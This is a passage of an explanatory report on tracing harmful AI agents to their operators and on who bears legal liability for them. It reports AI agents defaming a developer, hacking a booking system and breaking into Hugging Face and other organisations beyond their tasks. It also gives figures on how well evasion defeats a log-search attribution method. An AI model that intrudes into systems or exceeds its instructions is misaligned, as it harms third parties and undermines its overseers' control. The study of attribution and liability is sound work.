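The operator came forward in mid-February and called the agent a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reports that the operator had switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering the attack. Shambaugh had only GitHub logs to check this against, and estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted alone, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed it and a 5 percent chance that a human pretended to be an agent. It is therefore unclear whether this was a deliberate attack. The operator confessed anonymously,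 so Shambaugh still had nobody to hold responsible.

### Planting content for the deployer to find

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the victim's evidence with the deployer's. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants distinctive content where the agent will read it and notes the time. The investigator then asks deployers to search their logs from around that time. If a deployer finds the content in a session, it can look up the account. The operator doesn't have to cooperate, but the investigator must be able to reach the agent, for instance by replying to its messages or predicting which website it will visit next. Hugging Face could have used the method only while the agent was still reading its systems.

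If the operator isn't hiding, the investigator can plant something as simple as an invented reference code. In the conversation and hacking tests, the search recovered every code the researchers had planted. But exact wording is easily lost, so for hostile operators the investigator plants broader properties, such as a caller's mood or a web page's layout and purpose. Each property is common, but a particular combination is much rarer. The investigator picks a combination at random, keeps it secret from the operator, and asks the deployer for sessions that contain enough of its properties.

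The researchers tested this on synthetic conversations, on web pages, and on an agent that attempted practice break-ins. These are the results with five planted properties:

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions recovered | Unmarked sessions falsely matched | Marked sessions recovered despite determined evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% |
| Conversation | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
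| Cyber | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% |

The cyber figure for false matches is rough because it is based on only 150 sessions. The marked web and cyber examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the software more text to analyze and may have inflated the recovery rates.

Evasion clearly works in conversations, though it seems to make the agent less useful to its operator. In related tests, it removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from conversations, and it cut the hacking agent's share of completed break-ins from 39 to 17 percent in one test and from 31 to 9 percent in another. Those tests used different numbers of planted properties, so they don't show how much usefulness an operator would lose in getting the drop to 19 percent. A scammer whose script hardly depends on details might lose very little.

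False matches are a problem even without evasion, because a deployer has so many innocent customers. Take a stricter conversation setting, with nine planted properties and six needed for a match, which recovered 79 percent of marked sessions and falsely matched 0.2 percent of the others. Suppose that 50,000 sessions were active at the relevant time and one of them belonged to the harmful agent. The number of innocent sessions that match is about

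50,000 × 0.002 = 100.

The harmful session has a 79 percent chance of being on the list with the innocent sessions that also match. Any one match has less than a 1 percent chance of being the right one, so it is a lead but far from proof. If the investigator can reach the agent again and plant a new combination of properties, the list shrinks quickly. If errors are independent, on average only 0.2 innocent sessions would match both times, while the harmful one would have a 62 percent chance of doing so (0.79²). Real errors probably aren't independent, since some sessions naturally contain more of the properties than others.

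Chocron and colleagues intend for humans to review the matches. They acknowledge that ordinary investigations can already solve individual cases, but argue that these are too slow for the number of incidents agents will cause.

The method covers any agent whose model a deployer hosts, including agents built on open-weight models. It does not cover agents whose operators run the model themselves, because no deployer has logs of them. For a hosted agent, the search leads to an account, and the deployer's customer checks determine how much the account reveals about the person behind it.

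### Who may see the records

Most of the people in these records would have done nothing wrong. An ID need not contain a name, but service providers could combine what they know about an ID, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites. The times and details of an agent's tasks may be enough to identify its user. A deployer's list of which ID belongs to which account would attract thieves, and a government could demand it. *IDs for AI Systems* also warns that companies might use such data to rank users and unfairly deny some of them service.

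One remedy is to show each party only what it needs. A shop might learn that an agent has a valid safety certificate, while only government authorities could learn the user's name. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on log access that serve the same purpose, such as a compelling-need test for records that identify a user. The search that Chocron and colleagues propose also limits what is shared, because the deployer runs it internally and doesn't show the investigator unrelated sessions. They also want deployers to accept requests only from authorised bodies and to record each one for audit.

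China's system protects users well against companies, which never receive a name, but poorly against the state. Both bodies that hold the data belong to the same government, no technical barrier stops an improper request, and the system does not notify the person it identifies. Splitting the data also makes abuse harder to detect, because each body can log its own step in a trace, but an overseer who combined the two logs could identify people. He et al. consider the design defensible only where courts credibly constrain the authorities, and they decline to judge whether China meets that condition. A person defrauded by an anonymous agent also can't find out who ran it unless an authority agrees to start a trace.

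## Deciding who pays for the harm

Tracing a harmful agent to the person who released it gives the victim someone to sue, but that person may be unable to pay. The victim may then seek compensation from the deployer that ran the model or the developer that built it.

### The operator

An operator who gives an agent a harmful goal is the clearest wrongdoer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 40-year-old American law, makes it illegal to knowingly access a computer without authorisation, and someone who tells an agent to break into a database does so knowingly. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) reports that a White House executive order directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI for such break-ins or other crimes.

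Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, leads to the same result. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, applies it to software in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). A person who delegates a task often knows less than the agent does, has to leave it some discretion, and can't be sure of its loyalty. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on fast software whose decisions nobody can interpret, and he argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to support visibility and liability. In a deliberate release, though, the agent harms a stranger by doing what the operator wants, so the operator can't blame the agent's disloyalty.

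Some scholars would treat operators of AI agents like employers, who have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this rule applies only if the employee has committed a tort (a civil wrong), and that software without legal duties can't commit one. That leaves a gap when an agent does harm its operator didn't ask for. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, after which it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. The gap hardly matters when the operator orders the break-in, because giving the order is itself wrong.

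Collecting the money is much harder. MJ Rathbun's operator never gave a name. The group behind the Claude Code campaign works for the Chinese state, according to Anthropic, and is unlikely to pay a foreign court's award. An ordinary criminal with $50,000 who causes $5 million in damage can pay 1 percent of it. Insurance usually won't cover the rest, because liability policies generally exclude harm the policyholder intended.

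### Why proposals turn to companies

A large AI company has a known address and enough money to be worth suing. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that companies are often best placed to reduce the risk, because they have the most control over their systems and can build in safeguards. Liability would give them a strong incentive to do so. Under strict liability they would also buy insurance, and the price of their services would better reflect the harm those services cause. For example, if an agent service causes $3 of damage to strangers per customer each month, the provider would have to add about $3 to its monthly price, and a safer competitor could charge less.

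The argument from control applies differently to developers and deployers. A developer decides how to train and test a model, while a deployer can see what a particular customer's agent is doing and close the account. One company often does both. When the roles are separate, Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, would usually hold the leading AI labs primarily responsible, and companies that host or deploy a model partly responsible if their choices contribute to the harm.

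Legislative proposals divide liability between developers and deployers differently. Under the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes. They could ask a court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The model bill in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would exempt deployers from its new strict liability, on the grounds that small companies have little ability to test or fix a model they didn't build. It would also void contracts that pass a developer's liability to deployers.

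That exemption is poorly suited to deliberate release. If a criminal rents access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, the host is the only company that can monitor the agent. The bill leaves existing negligence law in place, so a host that ignored obvious warnings could still be liable, but the victim would have to prove that the host was careless.

### Strict liability and negligence

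Suppose that a company's model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that causes $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is

0.0001 × $1,000,000,000 = $100,000 a year.

A precaution that costs $40,000 a year would halve the chance of the attack, saving $50,000 in expected harm. It is worth taking.

Under strict liability, the company pays whenever the attack happens, however careful the company was. A company that can pay the full $1 billion takes the precaution, because spending $40,000 reduces its expected loss by $50,000. A company with only $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected loss only from $10,000 to $5,000, which doesn't justify spending $40,000.

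In a negligence case, the court would ask whether a reasonable company would have taken the precaution. One standard approach compares its cost with the expected harm it prevents. Since $40,000 is less than $50,000, a company that skipped the precaution was negligent and has to pay. A company that took it owes nothing, even if the attack happens anyway. The precaution therefore removes all of the company's expected liability instead of half:

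| Company's assets | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence | Takes the $40,000 precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | $50,000 | $100,000 | Under either rule |
| $500 million | $25,000 | $50,000 | Only under negligence |
| $100 million | $5,000 | $10,000 | Under neither rule |

A negligence rule does better for the middle company only if victims can prove their case. If a careless company escapes liability half the time because nobody can show what it failed to do, the savings in the negligence column halve and the advantage disappears. Negligence also leaves some victims without compensation, because even with the precaution there is a 1-in-20,000 chance of an attack, and the careful company owes nothing if one happens.

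Compulsory insurance could give the smallest company a reason to take the precaution. If the law required cover for the full billion dollars, a fair premium would be $100,000 a year without the precaution and $50,000 with it, ignoring the insurer's own costs. The saving would cover the cost of the precaution. The insurance has to be compulsory because the company wouldn't choose to pay $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. The insurer must also be able to check that the company takes the precaution, and to survive a billion-dollar claim.

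American courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, wants legislators to extend it to frontier AI development that causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Its bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most extortion and fraud would fall far below the harm threshold. The bill's key provisions don't include compulsory insurance, so a developer with few assets would have the same weak incentive as the company with $100 million.

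Without legislation, negligence will probably remain the main rule. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, but wants courts to make it easier to prove. Under his proposal, if a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. He would also extend the duty of care to some purely economic injuries, which matters for fraud victims because they often lose only money.

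### When somebody else commits the crime

Courts are generally reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate crime. A shop that sells a kitchen knife isn't liable for a stabbing merely because some buyers are violent. Lawyers say that an unforeseeable crime breaks the chain of responsibility between the first party's conduct and the harm.

A party can still be legally responsible for harm caused by someone else's crime if that crime is the danger it should have guarded against. A landlord who leaves the front door lock broken after several burglaries may have to compensate the next tenant who is burgled, even though the burglar acted deliberately. Similarly, a customer's criminal intent is a weak defence for a deployer that leaves the account open after receiving evidence that the customer's agent is defrauding people.

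A developer of open-weight models is in a more difficult position than the deployer. Some misuse of these models is clearly foreseeable, but the same is true of kitchen knives, so foreseeability alone may not make the developer liable. A victim would have a stronger case if the developer published the model without further safeguards after its own tests showed that it could carry out a ransomware attack. Since the developer can't watch or switch off downloaded copies, the lawsuit would mostly be about what it did before publication and whether it should have published the model at all.

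Operators often modify the models they download. Under the Future of Life Institute's second model bill (2026), on product liability, the developer counts as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests may be a substantial change, but it is easy to foresee, so the developer would probably remain liable. The strict liability bill would make developers of open-weight models pay for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later version for five years after release, though criminals could keep using the copies after that.

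Two practical problems would remain under either bill. A developer can argue that the criminal would have done the same damage with another downloadable model. Also, a victim who sues the developer does not need to find the operator but still has to identify the model the agent used. Hugging Face initially could not tell which model had attacked it, and a model that an operator runs privately would be even harder to identify.

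### The case against developer liability

The White House's policy framework on AI opposes making developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools, according to The Fulcrum. One reason to agree is that it seems unfair to make a developer pay for harm a criminal chose to do. That objection is weaker if the criminal remains liable too. A court could let the victim collect from the developer, who could then seek reimbursement from the criminal, though the developer would often get nothing back.

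A more serious objection to strict liability is that developers receive only part of the benefit their models create. Suppose a free model would be worth $1 billion to its users and cause an expected $10 million in harm through misuse. Releasing it would be good for society, but if the developer earns only $2 million from it, strict liability makes the release an expected loss of $8 million, and the developer keeps the model private. This is especially likely with open-weight models, whose users may pay nothing.

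In another commentary, the Institute for Law & AI responds to the worry that strict liability would hurt innovation by arguing that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This is a good answer for a company that can charge its customers for most of the benefit, but not for a developer that gives its model away. Negligence handles free models better because a court can count the benefits to everyone when it decides whether publication was reasonable, which Ramakrishnan gives as a reason to prefer it. But victims of a reasonable release would then have a claim only against a criminal they may never find.

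Liability could also make companies less willing to look for danger, because a developer that tests whether its model can run a ransomware attack, and records that it can, has produced evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society depends on them to find those risks. He concludes that no liability rule can fully solve this problem and that government or neutral experts need to check developers' work in advance. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) considers legal immunity as a reward for good governance. Immunity would reduce the fear of creating evidence, but a company with good paperwork could earn it even if its model was dangerous, unless someone independent also examined the model.

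### Credit for following standards

Chan and colleagues make the milder proposal that, when people run their own agents, courts deciding their liability should consider whether they followed visibility standards, for example by attaching an identifier and keeping logs. If a small business's agent unexpectedly damaged a customer's system, the business could show its logs as evidence of care. Without logs, it would have a harder time showing this.

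This gives honest operators a reason to follow standards that no deployer enforces. Criminals gain almost nothing from it, since good records don't excuse deliberate harm and may help prove it. It still helps indirectly against criminals, because if most honest operators attach identifiers to their agents, a bank can be stricter with agents that lack one without turning away many legitimate customers.

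### After the July 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI broke into Hugging Face, raising the question of who is liable when an agent does harm that nobody told it to do. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, and Meta and Google reported similar incidents. According to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil wrote that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently.

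A prosecutor's main difficulty is proving intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act refers repeatedly to acts done "knowingly" or "intentionally". Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that nothing indicated that the companies had directed their agents to enter other networks. He thinks that even if an agent acts intentionally, a court would find it hard to attribute that intention to the company. Calo told AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and building or prompting the system anyway. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, was more open to a case, saying that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

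The law firm Jones Walker describes a different approach by the legal scholars Gervais and Nay, who argue that courts have never needed to look inside a defendant's mind. Courts infer intent from conduct and already attribute employees' knowledge to corporations, which have no minds. But that attribution usually starts with a person who knew something. In the July incidents, as the companies describe them, nobody at the company knew about the break-in when it began, so a court would have to attribute the software's behaviour itself to the company.

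Civil claims look more promising because they require less proof and can rest on negligence. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company wouldn't take legal action for now. By the end of September, however, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. More than a dozen state attorneys general had also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could argue that nobody had seen such a break-out before, but Calo expects that argument to be much harder for later defendants to make.

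When someone releases a harmful agent deliberately, their instructions to it may prove intent, but prosecutors may be unable to find them. The developer is a poor substitute in a criminal case. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models to commit crimes, and shouldn't punish someone who lawfully built a model that a criminal later changed and spread. Most open-weight developers belong to the second group.

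### Current and proposed laws

Several American bills would give victims a clearer claim against developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

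Whether the SAFE AI Act would cover a deliberate release depends on whose intention counts. If an operator orders an agent to encrypt a hospital's files and it does so, the operator intended the action but the developer didn't. The hospital could sue the developer if the court looked at the developer's intention, but not if it looked at the operator's, unless the agent went beyond its orders and attacked a second hospital. Looking at the operator's intention fits the ordinary meaning of a model acting unintentionally and the incidents that preceded the draft, so victims of deliberate releases would need clearer wording to rely on the Act.

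Foreign developers are a further problem because some of the best open-weight models come from China. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name a representative in the United States to receive legal papers before they make a system available there. Those that failed to do so could not deploy any AI system in the country. This would work well against a company that sells to American customers, but much less well against one that publishes a model on a foreign website and has no American assets for a court to seize.

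The state laws on frontier AI concentrate on prevention. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which Brookings describes as outcomes that could cause more than fifty deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Only the state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties for safety violations under the law, and the penalties don't compensate victims. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also enforced by the attorney general and gives victims no new right to sue. Both bills deliberately moved away from the developer liability in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

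Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The duties to publish, report and submit to audits do not compensate victims for their losses. But an audit or a published safety plan could help a victim who sues under ordinary negligence law, for instance by showing that a developer ignored its own rules.

In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. If a defect helped to cause the damage, a third party's act, such as a criminal's misuse of a model, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. However, the victim still has to show that a model that followed a criminal's instructions was defective.

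The directive compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to a company's data, so it would not have given Hugging Face a claim, nor would it give one to somebody who sends money to a scam agent. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could protect a hobbyist who publishes a model from liability.

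A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over carelessness. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for liability legislation after the recent incidents and interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. One disputed point is who should be responsible for harm during testing, before a model reaches the market.
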